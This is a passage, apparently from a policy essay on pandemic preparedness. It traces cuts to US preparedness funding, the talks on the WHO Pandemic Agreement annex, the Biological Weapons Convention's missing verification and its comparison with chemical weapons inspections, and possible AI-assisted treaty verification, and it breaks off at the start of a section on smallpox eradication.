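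Vaccines would receive $24.2 billion, drugs $11.8 billion and diagnostic tests $5.0 billion, together 63% of the total. Early warning and monitoring would get $5.4 billion and the US public health system $6.5 billion. Protective equipment and cleaner air, which work even against pathogens nobody has identified yet, would get only $3.1 billion combined.

A single office, "Mission Control," would manage the whole program and could move money between projects. Eric Lander, the President's science adviser, explained the reasoning in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Call by Office of Science and Technology Policy Director* (2021). He said the country needed vaccines, tests, treatments and tracking together, just as even a great booster rocket needs a capsule that can land.

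### From $30 billion to $3 billion

The American Rescue Plan, which President Biden signed in March 2021, included $10 billion for pandemic preparedness. At the end of that month he proposed another $30 billion over four years. Democrats then planned to put this money into a $3.5 trillion bill on climate and social programs, which became the Build Back Better Act. They planned to pass it without Republican votes through reconciliation, a budget procedure that requires only a simple majority in the Senate.

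By the summer, negotiators were considering cutting the $30 billion to as little as $5 billion because paid leave, universal prekindergarten and other priorities were competing for the same money, according to The Hill's *Democrats consider scaling back new funds to fight next pandemic*. Twenty-five organizations, including the Mayo Clinic and the Association of American Medical Colleges, had urged Congress to provide the full amount. Gabriel Bankman-Fried of the advocacy group Guarding Against Pandemics said it "defies belief" that anyone had to fight for this money after COVID-19 (Common Dreams, 2021).

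In September the White House reduced its request to at least $15 billion, as a down payment on the $65.3 billion plan. Lander told reporters he was "very optimistic" about getting it. The House bill introduced later that month contained slightly more, $15.8 billion, along with $36 billion for public health infrastructure such as local health departments and the training of doctors and nurses.

The autumn cuts reduced pandemic preparedness funding by a larger share than the bill as a whole. KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021) compared the original bill with the version under consideration in early November. The whole bill had shrunk by half, to $1.75 trillion. Public health infrastructure funding had fallen by 55%, and pandemic preparedness funding had fallen by 81%, to $3 billion. Of that $3 billion, $1.4 billion was for laboratories, $1.3 billion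 was for the stockpile, vaccine factories, drug ingredients and BARDA combined, and $300 million was for the Food and Drug Administration.

The House passed the bill on November 19, 2021 (KFF, *Potential Costs and Impact of Health Provisions*, 2021). The Senate was evenly divided, so Democrats needed all of their own votes, and Joe Manchin of West Virginia refused to vote for it. Fortune (2022) reports that the climate provisions were a sticking point for him. In August 2022, Democrats instead passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which had nearly $369 billion for climate and clean power but no comparable program for pandemics.

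Meanwhile, the White House had requested a larger sum in March 2022: $88.2 billion over five years, including $40 billion for countermeasures and protective equipment, $28 billion for CDC and $12.1 billion for NIH (White House, 2022). The funding would have been mandatory, meaning that Congress commits it in advance and doesn't have to approve it again each year. This was the closest any administration came to the steady funding the Commission wanted, but Congress did not provide it. Axios' *Congress' pandemic prep effort receives mixed reviews* (2022) reported that the spending law of December 2022 increased some funding for public health and hospital preparedness but included no major new funding for pandemics.

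| Date | Proposal or law | New money for preparedness |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | American Rescue Plan, enacted | $10 billion |
| March 2021 | President's first proposal | $30 billion over 4 years |
| September 2021 | White House plan | $65.3 billion over 7 to 10 years, with at least $15 billion at once |
| September 2021 | Build Back Better, as introduced | $15.8 billion |
| November 2021 | Build Back Better, reduced version | $3 billion |
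| March 2022 | Budget request for fiscal 2023 | $88.2 billion over 5 years |
| December 2022 | Year-end spending law, enacted | No major new funding |

The figures for Build Back Better leave out its money for public health infrastructure, some of which would also have helped in a pandemic, especially the $7 billion for health departments and the CDC. This is why The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness* put the reduced version at about $10 billion.

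### Nobody voted the plans down

Congress never voted separately on either plan, so no member had to go on record against faster vaccines. The Apollo Program was a private commission's report, and the White House plan reached Congress as a few lines in a very large bill.

Few people seem to have argued that the technology would not work. The nearest thing to an objection on the merits was Republicans' argument in 2022 that earlier laws had already provided billions. They were responding to a separate request for money to fight COVID-19 itself, but the argument also applies to preparedness, and it has some force given how much Congress had spent since 2020. Critics of Build Back Better did not necessarily think its $3 billion for pandemic preparedness was too much. Fox News attacked the bill for spending nearly 185 times as much on climate change as on preparing for pandemics.

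Democrats had already cut $12.8 billion to protect things they wanted more when Manchin's refusal kept the last $3 billion from becoming law. Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat who wanted more money for BARDA, told The Hill that preparedness had less organized advocacy behind it than other issues and was not as "sexy" as climate change. He also wondered whether Congress had amnesia about the worst of COVID-19.

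Cost alone doesn't explain why the plan failed. Lawmakers could afford the $30 billion, which was under 1% of the original bill, but they ranked other things higher in the negotiation. A low ranking is easier to change than majority opposition to the plan on its merits, which more lobbying would probably not have overcome. Preparedness could do better in a year when fewer programs compete for the money, or with a committee chair who insists on funding it.

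### The parts adopted under other names

The December 2022 spending law that left out the large proposed funding did include the PREVENT Pandemics Act. Senators Patty Murray, a Democrat, and Richard Burr, a Republican, led the work on the act. It combined ideas from 41 bills and 35 senators, according to Sekar (2023), in *PREVENT Pandemics Act (P.L. 117-328, Division FF, Title II)*. The Senate passed the whole spending package by 68 to 29 and the House by 225 to 201, according to the Association of American Medical Colleges.

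Much of the act corresponds to items in the two plans:

| What the plans proposed | What the government adopted |
|---|---|
| A "Mission Control" office | The White House Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy |
| A national forecasting center | A CDC forecasting center, which the administration set up in 2021, and provisions on forecasting in the 2022 act |
| Research on prototype viruses | Research centers for pathogens of pandemic concern |
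| Widespread genetic sequencing | Provisions on sequencing and surveillance of pathogens |
| Factories ready to switch to a new product | Provisions on "warm-base" manufacturing of countermeasures |
| Easier approval for platform technologies | A section on platform technologies at the Food and Drug Administration |
| Research into laboratory safety | A section on research to improve biosafety |
| A single biodefense budget | A government-wide report on biodefense spending |

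The last item comes from the budget office, which describes it as covering activities that broadly support biodefense (OMB, 2023). The act also gave a legal basis to ARPA-H, a new agency for risky health research that could take on some of the same problems. In its first progress report, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2022), the administration said it was already working on several of the plan's capabilities.

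These adoptions are real but limited. The PREVENT Pandemics Act mainly creates programs and assigns duties to agencies, and Congress has to fund them separately. Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security warned in 2021 that the White House plan could become "a smart unfunded mandate," and much of it did. The new White House office coordinates agencies, whereas the original plan's Mission Control would have held the money for the whole program.

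Later budgets did little to fill the gap. In March 2024 a spending package gave BARDA $65 million more, the stockpile $15 million more, and medical supply chains $10 million. Axios (2024) reported that the package also took back $4.3 billion in COVID-19 funds, while renewal of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act remained stalled. The agencies' 2026 estimate of their needs shows how much is still unfunded.

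Some of the new institutions have also weakened. The White House pandemic office had 15 employees in 2024, emptied in 2025, and had two employees in July 2026, according to SEJ's *White House's Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026). Managers at the NIH institute for infectious diseases ordered staff to remove the words "biodefense" and "pandemic preparedness" from its website, according to CIDRAP's *NIAID staffers ordered to remove biodefense, pandemic preparedness language on website*. Programs that still exist in law are easier to revive, but they can't protect anyone without staff.

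### The Pandemic Fund

The White House's 2022 request also included $4.5 billion to start a fund at the World Bank for countries that cannot pay for their own preparedness. The fund opened later that year as the Pandemic Fund. It gives grants to low- and middle-income countries for disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers.

When donors were setting up the Pandemic Fund, the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank estimated that pandemic preparedness needed another $10.5 billion a year in international funding. The fund raised about $2 billion from all donors in its first two years, less than half of what the White House had wanted the United States alone to give. That covered roughly a tenth of the gap for those two years.

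The comparison is a little unfair, because nobody expected one fund to close the gap alone. Donors also give aid directly, and countries that receive grants add their own money. The two organizations that estimated the gap also had an interest in the fund's success, but even if the true gap were half as large, the fund would have covered only a fifth of it.

Governments created the Pandemic Fund within three years of the start of the COVID-19 crisis, but then gave it only a fraction of the money it needed. The same thing happened with the American programs.

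### The WHO Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

WHO member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement on May 20, 2025. According to WHO, the agreement is legally binding, but it cannot take effect yet because negotiators postponed the hardest part, an annex. *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (Cullinan, 2026) reports that countries cannot implement the agreement without this annex.

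The annex covers a trade that negotiators call pathogen access and benefit-sharing. The country where a new virus appears has the first samples and can read the genetic sequence. Companies, usually elsewhere, need both to make tests, drugs and vaccines. In return, the country wants a guarantee that it will receive some of those products without having to wait for richer buyers to be supplied first. If it doesn't trust the guarantee, it has a reason to withhold the samples, which would delay the products for everyone.

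Governments broadly agree on this bargain but disagree about how to enforce it. The group of African countries insists that access and benefits be on an equal footing. It has proposed a "federated model" in which countries or regions keep the samples and data. Before using them, a manufacturer would have to accept an access agreement with the country or region and sign a benefit-sharing contract with WHO.

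Others argue that manufacturers may be able to get the genetic sequences anyway. If so, the poorer countries have less bargaining power than they think. Pakistan replied on behalf of its region that finding a sequence somewhere is different from having timely, lawful and traceable access to it, and that countries will share quickly once they can see what they will get in return. Indonesia, speaking for another group of states, said no country wants its pandemic response to depend on charity.

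Paperwork in the first week of an outbreak could use up a good part of a 100-day vaccine schedule, but a country that expects nothing in return may not share at all.

The talks moved slowly through 2026. In July the negotiators agreed they needed more time (WHO, 2026). In September they were still discussing which pathogens count as having "pandemic potential" and which laboratories and databases should take part. Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026) describes a calm mood and converging positions, but no consensus. A few delegations thought there was no reason to rush, given what was at stake. That same month, one of the agreement's architects took the opposite view in Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026).

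Two more weeks of talks ended on November 13. The Brazilian co-chair, Tovar da Silva Nunes, reported considerable progress on both access and benefits, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The countries now aim to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*. That would be two years after they adopted the agreement and more than seven after COVID-19 appeared. Governments would then still have to ratify it, probably without the United States, since President Trump ordered the country in January 2025 to leave WHO and stop negotiating on the agreement.

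The negotiation has been slow but has not failed so far. Its delay is also poor evidence about measures that one country can buy for itself.

### How much the failure proves

The events of 2021 are some of the strongest evidence for the view that politics will never protect humanity from pandemics. By that summer, COVID-19 had killed more than 600,000 Americans. One party controlled the White House and both houses of Congress, its leaders had asked for $30 billion for pandemic preparedness, and it could pass the spending without opposition votes. In a poll by Data for Progress, a think tank campaigning for the money, 71% of voters supported the proposal. Lawmakers still cut preparedness much more deeply than the rest of the bill.

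Tom Frieden, who led CDC under President Obama, told The Hill, "We will not have another moment like this in our lifetimes," and predicted that if Congress did not act then, it never would. He has not been proved wrong so far, as memories have faded and the office that Congress created is nearly empty. A worse pandemic might change lawmakers' minds, but the protection would come too late for the people it killed.

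This argument rests on very few attempts. The reconciliation bill, the 2022 budget request and the year-end law all came before the same Congress within about 15 months. They faced the same leaders, the same narrow majority and the same competing priorities, so they count as closer to one failure than three. Lawmakers were also still paying for the COVID-19 response when advocates asked them to consider the next pandemic. It would also be inaccurate to say that Congress did nothing, because it had passed $10 billion for preparedness in March 2021.

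A simple calculation shows how little a short run of failures can establish. Suppose each two-year Congress has a 1 in 4 chance of passing a large preparedness program. The chance that three in a row fail to do so is

0.75³ ≈ 42%,

so the record since 2021 would be unsurprising. Yet over 20 years, or ten Congresses, the chance that at least one succeeds would be

1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 94%.

The same record also fits a chance of 1 in 50 per Congress, which would give only an 18% chance of success in 20 years. Three failures are too few to distinguish between these possibilities.

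The calculation assumes that each Congress has the same chance, but Frieden argues that the first one had the best. He is probably right about a single huge package, but less so about institutions, which Congress has often created later. It created Project BioShield three years after the anthrax letters and passed the law that led to BARDA after five. By that standard the PREVENT Pandemics Act passed quickly, although the funding that should have followed is now late.

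A single $65 billion program looks unlikely in the next few years, which should worry anyone whose plan for surviving an engineered pandemic depends on it. The history is much weaker evidence about the prospects of smaller measures, several of which passed with votes from both parties. It also doesn't show whether a vaccine against any virus could be developed in 100 days, because Congress cut the funding before anyone could find out.

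## The Biological Weapons Convention: a small support office and no inspections

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans states from developing, making or stockpiling biological weapons. In 2006 its members decided to create its first office, the Implementation Support Unit (ISU). The ISU, a team of UN officials in Geneva, opened in August 2007 with three professional staff, according to UN Geneva's *New Unit Created to Combat Biological Weapons* (2007).

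Ten years later the ISU nearly closed. In March 2017 the Russian, British and American ambassadors warned their colleagues that there was only enough money to extend the staff's contracts until the end of April. According to Arms Control Law's *Pay up in the name of BW disarmament* (2017), the convention's whole budget for the year was only $1,109,500, and members were $379,557 behind on their payments. Brazil owed 78.6% of the missing money. Most of the other debtors, 107 states, owed less than $1,000 each, and 51 of those owed less than $100.

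Accounting rules turned these debts into a crisis. The UN had begun to require the cash before renewing a contract, and its new software did not let staff pay salaries with money budgeted for other purposes, such as translation. Members created a reserve fund in 2018, which eased the problem but did not solve it, according to CBW Events (2024), a service that publishes daily reports from BWC meetings.

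### Four posts and $2.1 million a year

The BWC's Implementation Support Unit (ISU) has four posts, according to its *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025). Members added the fourth in 2022 at a Review Conference, which they hold about every five years. That post expires in 2027 unless they renew it. The United Nations' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five ISU officers and an intern, probably more than the four posts because donors pay for some of them.

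The convention's annual budget is just over $2.1 million, according to *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2024), an introduction by the UN's disarmament office, UNODA. That sum covers both meetings and staff. The United Nations (2010) estimated that interpretation, translation and other meeting services would cost $1.25 million in 2011, excluding the Implementation Support Unit (ISU). The ISU's staff organize the meetings, collect members' annual reports, help governments write the ban into national law, and encourage the eight states still outside the treaty to join.

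A much bigger office would cost very little. A mid-level UN political officer in Geneva earns between $139,444 and $182,591 a year, according to UNTalent's job listing *Political Affairs Officer*. If each new officer cost $250,000 including benefits and overheads, ten more would cost $2.5 million. That would more than triple the ISU's staff and bring the convention's budget to about $4.6 million. Members share the bill according to the UN's usual scale, so rich states pay most of it. Almost two-thirds of members now pay less than $1,000 a year, and none of those would pay more than about $2,200. ASPR, the US preparedness agency, spends $2.5 million about every six hours at its 2026 level of funding.

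Some governments already give much more than this voluntarily. The European Union has given over €14 million since 2006, mostly for training in developing countries, according to UNODA. A single grant from the Government of Canada, *Strengthening the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention (BTWC) in Africa*, provides 4.5 million Canadian dollars between 2026 and 2029, more than the convention's annual core budget.

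However, CBW Events (2025) reported that many delegations struggle to get their governments to agree to even small increases in their compulsory payments. A diplomat may face as much paperwork asking a finance ministry for an extra $2,000 as for $2 million. But a government that can afford to send a delegation to Geneva can also afford its share of the ISU's budget.

A better explanation is that members disagree about what the treaty's institutions should do, and any one member can stop the others from strengthening those institutions. The ISU has no permanent legal basis and continues only if each Review Conference renews it, as its chief reminded delegates in 2023 (BWPP, 2023). Since 2022, the annual meetings that should manage the budget have not properly discussed it or the ISU's work, because Russian objections have kept them from adopting their rules of procedure (CBW Events, 2025).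 Preparedness in Washington lost funding to other uses, but the amounts in Geneva are so small that members did not need to cut anything else to provide them.

### Chemical weapons have 500 officials and inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, 22 years after the BWC. Its permanent body in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), has around 500 staff and a budget of roughly €80 million a year. In 2023, one OPCW fund for cybersecurity and building security held €815,779 (OPCW, 2023), about 40% of the BWC's total annual spending.

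| | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 189 | 193 |
| Permanent staff | 4 posts | About 500 |
| Annual budget | Just over $2.1 million | Roughly €80 million |
| Routine inspections | None | Declared weapons sites and many chemical plants |
| If one member suspects another | Consultations, or a complaint to the UN Security Council | An inspection that the suspect cannot refuse |
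| How members decide | Consensus | Two-thirds vote on important matters if consensus fails |
| Members that do not pay | Reminders | Can lose their vote |

By July 2023, OPCW inspectors had supervised the destruction of every chemical weapons stockpile that members had declared. They also visit ordinary chemical plants to check that companies are not diverting dangerous products. Members have never used their right to demand a surprise inspection of another state, partly because a search that found nothing would embarrass the state that requested it.

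Inspections have not stopped all cheating. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up a large declared stockpile, but OPCW investigators later concluded that its forces had kept using chemical weapons. Russia finished destroying its declared weapons in 2017. The British government says Russian agents used a nerve agent in Salisbury, England, the next year. But the OPCW produced public evidence, and in 2021 its members voted to suspend Syria's voting rights. The BWC has nobody to gather such evidence and no procedure for voting to suspend a member's rights.

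An inspectorate as large as the OPCW would cost less than 3% of ASPR's 2026 funding, so cost would not rule it out. It is harder to say whether it could do for biological weapons what the OPCW does for chemical weapons.

### A ban that depends on purpose

The two treaties began as one negotiation. In 1968 Britain proposed dealing with biological weapons separately, because joint talks on chemical and biological weapons had stalled. President Nixon gave up the American biological weapons program in November 1969. The Soviet Union accepted a separate treaty in 1971, and the BWC opened for signature in April 1972. Few governments then thought biological weapons useful in war, which made a ban easier to accept without inspections.

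Verification means checking whether states obey a treaty, through procedures such as declarations and inspections. It is difficult for this convention partly because the ban in Article I depends on what somebody intends to do with an agent. States may not hold biological agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. A tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, and a defense laboratory needs dangerous pathogens to test whether treatments work.

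Chemical weapons inspectors have an easier task than biological weapons inspectors would. Nerve agents have almost no peaceful uses, and an army needs many tonnes of them to fight. But living organisms multiply, so a state could keep a small sample instead of a large stock. A biological weapons facility could also be small, and staff could clean it before inspectors arrived.

A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can consult it under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. But any of the Council's five permanent members can veto an investigation, and all five have advanced biological research. The Council is also a political body. In 2022 it voted down Russia's demand for an investigation of US-supported laboratories in Ukraine. The United States had dismissed Russia's allegations as disinformation.

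Since 1986 members have also agreed to exchange information every year about their high-security laboratories, defense research, unusual outbreaks and vaccine factories. As of September 2025, the most reports submitted in a single year was 113, from 60% of members. The ISU collects and distributes these reports, but nobody has the job of checking whether they are true.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

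After the Cold War, the treaty's members tried to address its lack of inspections. In 1991 they asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study verification from a purely scientific and technical standpoint. The group examined 21 possible measures, from reading scientific publications and studying satellite images to interviewing staff and taking samples inside a laboratory. In 1993 it concluded that no single measure could show whether a state was complying, but that some measures, especially in combination, could strengthen the treaty.

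Negotiations on a legally binding protocol started in 1995 and took 24 sessions. By spring 2001 their chairman, the Hungarian ambassador Tibor Tóth, had produced a full draft. It would have required states to declare their biodefense programs, their highest-security laboratories and certain vaccine plants. Officials from a new international organization would have visited some of those sites, chosen at random, and asked for clarification when a declaration looked wrong. A member that suspected a violation could have requested an investigation of a site or of a suspicious outbreak.

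In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the draft protocol, even with changes. He argued that it would not make cheating easier to detect, would do little to deter it, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. At the Review Conference that December, the United States proposed ending the group's mandate. The conference broke up and did not resume until the following year.

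Each of the American objections had some merit. A visitor who finds a fermenter in a declared vaccine plant learns almost nothing about the state's intentions, and a government that wants to cheat can do so in an undeclared building. Drug companies worried that visitors would learn production methods or take samples of valuable strains, since a competitor who obtains a microbe may have most of what it needs to copy the product. Defense laboratories worried about revealing which attacks their country could not yet withstand. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported on secret US defensive projects that some experts thought came close to the limits of the treaty. Visitors might well have misread these projects or asked awkward questions about them.

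Supporters of the protocol replied that it could be useful without proving compliance. A declaration gives other states something specific to compare with their own intelligence, and a false one is itself a violation. Under a system of visits, a state running a secret program must also invent a cover story for each site and teach it to the staff. This takes effort, and it means more people know that something is wrong.

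The protocol's supporters had the better argument on deterrence, although nobody can be sure it would have worked. The alternative was a treaty with no checks, and a weak inspection system is better than none unless it creates false confidence. The objection about trade secrets was weaker than the objection about intentions. Chemical companies also have secrets, and OPCW inspectors work under rules that let a company cover equipment or withhold certain documents. Similar precautions in biology, however, would have made visits less informative.

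Several developing countries wanted the protocol to loosen Western controls on exports of biological equipment, and Western governments refused. The talks might have failed over this dispute even if the United States had stayed.

### What the Soviet Union hid

The worst known violation of the BWC began almost as soon as states had signed it. The Soviet Union, one of three governments that kept the treaty's official documents, ran the largest biological weapons program in history throughout the 1970s and 1980s. The program employed tens of thousands of people, many in institutes that appeared to do civilian research. It remained active until at least 1992, according to the encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention*.

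Other governments had one major clue, a 1979 anthrax leak from a military facility in the city of Sverdlovsk that killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The US government suspected an accident at a weapons site, but some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and no outside investigators could inspect the site. Independent researchers confirmed the leak only after the Soviet Union collapsed.

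Western governments learned the scale of the program when a senior Soviet scientist defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the violations in 1992, and Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit one another's sites. Western experts saw several civilian institutes, but Russia never opened its military laboratories. The Russians toured American drug company sites, which left some companies more hostile to the protocol. The arrangement had stalled by the mid-1990s.

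Would inspections have exposed the program sooner? Suppose that declarations and visits had given other states only a 10% chance each year of finding convincing evidence. The program went on for at least 17 years after the BWC took effect, so the chance of finding it at some point would have been

1 − 0.9¹⁷ ≈ 83%.

This calculation illustrates the supporters' argument that even poor inspections can be dangerous to a large program that has to stay hidden for decades. It assumes that inspectors would have reached the right places. If Soviet officials had kept them away from every important site, the annual chance of detection could have been close to zero, although a state that keeps refusing visits also raises suspicion. A program with 50 staff that lasts for two years would be much harder to detect.

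The Soviet case proves that a major power could break the BWC for years without any consequence, but not that the treaty is worthless. Richard Guthrie points out in *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) that biological weapons have not spread as widely as many commentators feared, and he gives the convention much of the credit. The treaty's influence is hard to separate from the weapons' limited military appeal. But a government that wants biological weapons today must work in secret and lie to 188 other members, which is a real burden.

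### The working group, 2022 to 2026

Verification returned to the agenda in December 2022, when the treaty's Review Conference set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. The conference could not agree on a declaration about how the treaty was working. The United Nations' *Final Document of the Ninth Review Conference* (2022) lists seven subjects for the group: international cooperation, scientific developments, transparency, compliance and verification, national laws, help for states that are attacked, and the treaty's organization and finances. Members gave the group 15 days of meetings a year and hoped it would finish by the end of 2025.

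It did not. A separate annual meeting that December went worse. Delegates from 119 countries came to Geneva for three days of scheduled talks, but the meeting closed on its first day after procedural objections from Russia, according to CBW Events' *A brief Meeting of States Parties and a chance for more consultations* (2025). Russia had raised the same objections in the previous two years. The members agreed on little besides dates for 2026.

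The working group's ninth session, from August 17 to 21, 2026, started badly but then improved. The chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, had marked each passage of the draft report in green if delegates had formally agreed to it and in yellow if they had agreed only in informal talks. He expected to turn most of the yellow text green on the first morning. A delegation objected to the first yellow paragraph, and others then reopened passages they had accepted in private. Meyer told the delegates to go home and consider whether they wanted to be serious.

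By the end of the week, 93.5% of the text was green or yellow. Small groups had settled a dispute over how a new scientific advisory body would report to members and agreed on most of the wording about what future verification talks should cover. Iran and the United States both asked for more time to study a transparency proposal.

The 93.5% figure makes the group look closer to success than it was. Delegates agree to individual passages on the understanding that they will later accept the whole document, and if they do not, the green text binds nobody. The hardest questions were also among those still unresolved. Guthrie thought the dispute over export restrictions was probably the most difficult. Some countries want to be able to challenge a refusal to sell them equipment, while exporters insist on their right to refuse a sale that might contribute to a weapon. This dispute resembles the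 one over access and benefits in the WHO Pandemic Agreement but is decades older.

The group's final session opened on December 7, with five days to finish the report. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in a video address that AI risked dramatically increasing the threat from biological weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026). The next Review Conference will consider the outcome in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who led the 2022 conference, warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding."

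Agreement would not bring inspections either. The draft would create the scientific advisory body, another body to promote cooperation, and a further working group to continue discussing verification. In August, delegates were still arguing about whether any resulting measures could be legally binding. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) adds that new bodies will matter only if members give them money, expertise and political support. A verification system agreed through this process is therefore many years away at best.

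### What consensus costs

Most delegations broadly support the draft. Guthrie names Russia and Iran as the two that had objected in recent sessions before August, when the United States also opposed several passages. Because decisions require consensus, one state can block the draft without giving a convincing reason. It can also stall the draft for years. CBW Events (2025) reported that some members insist only a Review Conference can take decisions, so a proposal that misses the 2027 conference might have to wait until about 2032.

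However, governments have a serious reason to keep the rule. A majority could vote for inspections, but it could not make Russia or the United States admit the inspectors. A system that covered only willing states would miss many of the most capable laboratories.

The treaty offers a partial way around this. Under Article XI, an amendment takes effect for the states that accept it once a majority of members have done so, so ninety-five governments could in principle set up declarations and visits among themselves and let others join later. This would do little about a secret program in a hostile major power, but it could give the participating states practice and make refusal more conspicuous. Some delegates have quietly wondered whether a different forum would serve better. Guthrie suggests the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons and could support investigations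 of alleged attacks.

### Could AI verify the treaty?

Although the United States had rejected the protocol, President Trump told the UN General Assembly on September 23, 2025, that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the BWC by pioneering "an AI verification system that everyone can trust." He did not explain in the speech how the system would work.

Some of the work suits AI. Four officials cannot compare more than a hundred national reports each year with satellite images and with scientific papers, company records, customs data and job advertisements in dozens of languages. AI models can do much of this now, and they could detect, for example, that an institute has stopped publishing but still buys equipment.

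Iraq shows how useful such comparisons can be. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors looked for a biological weapons program that Iraq denied having. They learned from suppliers that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could have needed. Faced with this evidence, Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had produced biological agents. The inspectors found this mismatch without AI, but software could look for similar ones in every country at once.

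Finding suspicious patterns is only the beginning, because most of them will have innocent explanations. Suppose there are 10,000 relevant sites in the world and 10 of them hide weapons work. An excellent system flags 95% of the guilty sites and only 1% of the innocent ones. It would correctly flag 9.5 sites on average and wrongly flag

0.01 × 9,990 ≈ 100.

Fewer than one in ten of the flagged sites would be violating the treaty, and somebody would have to visit about 110 sites to find out which ones. These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever violations are rare. False alarms can also be disastrous. As part of its case for war in 2003, the United States accused Iraq of having mobile biological weapons laboratories, but nobody ever found any.

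AI might also help protect companies' trade secrets during inspections. A program could examine a factory's production records on the factory's own computers and report only whether they were consistent with making vaccines, so inspectors would not see how the products were made. Nuclear experts have worked on similar devices, called information barriers, to confirm that an object is a warhead without revealing its design. The company would have to trust that the program was not copying its secrets, and inspectors would have to trust that the company had not tampered with the program or given it false records.

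That does little to remove the political obstacle. Russia is unlikely to accept an accusation based on an American model, and the United States would not accept one based on a Chinese model. An international model would need an organization to run it, data from every member, and agreement on what happens after an alarm. Members would have to settle all of this by consensus. In August 2026, less than a year after Trump's speech, CBW Events reported that the United States was raising questions about the words "legally binding" in the passages on verification. Washington may have had a voluntary system in mind, but states with something to hide could decline to take part.

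AI could thus reduce the technical difficulty, perhaps by a lot, and make one of the old objections easier to answer. That would be useful because governments would find it harder to use weak technology as an excuse. Today's models are good enough to start, so the proposal is not a reason to build riskier ones. A superintelligence might find hidden laboratories without anyone's permission by combining intercepted messages with everything else it could observe. This would be espionage by whoever controlled it, and they would still need either the cooperation of other states or the power to coerce them.

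### Outbreaks and attackers outside the treaty's reach

The BWC is the best example in biodefense of protection that has proved politically unattainable. Its members have known for half a century that it lacks inspections, the money involved is negligible, and more than 20 years after the protocol collapsed they are still negotiating what to discuss. This record is good evidence for doubting that rival states will ever verify a ban on biological weapons.

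This evidence covers only a narrow part of pandemic risk, because even perfect weapons inspections would not stop a virus from passing from an animal to a farmer and starting a natural outbreak. Mistrust over weapons also does not prevent all cooperation on disease, since the United States and the Soviet Union worked together against smallpox during the Cold War.

The treaty binds states, not attackers who work independently of them, but Article IV requires each state to ban and prevent biological weapons on its own territory. The BWC Implementation Support Unit warns of a growing risk that terrorists will obtain such weapons, while UNODA notes that some experts still see considerable practical hurdles, especially for groups without state support. International inspectors would rarely find a small group in a rented building. Police, laboratory security and companies that screen DNA orders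 have a better chance, and a single country can pay for all of them.

Inspections can miss an individual attacker even in a laboratory they cover. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefense laboratory had sent the anthrax letters of 2001, though a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. If the FBI was right, an inspector visiting before the attacks would have found anthrax in a laboratory that had a legitimate reason to keep it.

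The treaty's weakness matters most for secret state programs, which have the money and staff to make something much worse than a terrorist could. Ashish Jha, the former White House COVID-19 coordinator, worries most about an accident at one of these programs. Even without inspections, other countries can prepare on their own for what might escape.

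## Smallpox eradication and Operation Warp Speed

WHO led a campaign that eradicated smallpox in 1977. In 2020 the US government's Operation Warp Speed helped deliver COVID-19 vaccines eleven months after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. These are the two strongest counterexamples to the idea that governments cannot protect people from pandemics without advanced AI. But both programs had advantages that may be absent in the next pandemic.

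### Smallpox before 1967

The most common form of smallpox killed about a third of the people who caught it. Manela's *A Pox on Your Narrative* cites an estimate of 300 million deaths in the twentieth century, more than twice the toll of all the century's wars. Europe and North America had largely eliminated the disease by the 1950s with a vaccine that dated from 1796, but smallpox remained common in Brazil and much of Asia and Africa.

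In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed a global eradication campaign to the World Health Assembly, WHO's governing body. The Assembly agreed in 1959 but provided almost no money. The United States, WHO's largest donor, was backing a campaign against malaria and had little enthusiasm for a Soviet idea. Until 1966 the smallpox program had one medical officer in Geneva and about five people in the field. According to the Center for Global Development's *Eradicating Smallpox*, WHO's director-general reported every year that the work was going badly for lack of funds, and the Assembly each time called for more money but never received it.

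The world had eradicated smallpox by 1977, though an observer in 1965 could have taken this record as proof that it never would. The malaria campaign was failing at the time, and many scientists thought human pathogens were too well adapted to eradicate.

The United States came to support eradication for reasons that had little to do with smallpox. The Vietnam War was damaging its reputation in poorer countries, and President Johnson wanted a project to mark the UN's International Cooperation Year. Eradicating smallpox was a cheap and uncontroversial choice. In May 1965 he committed the country to helping end the disease by 1975. The next year the World Health Assembly approved an intensified program by only two votes, according to Origins, a history magazine. The program's first annual budget was $2.4 million, or about $50,000 for each country that needed help.

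### Surveillance and ring vaccination

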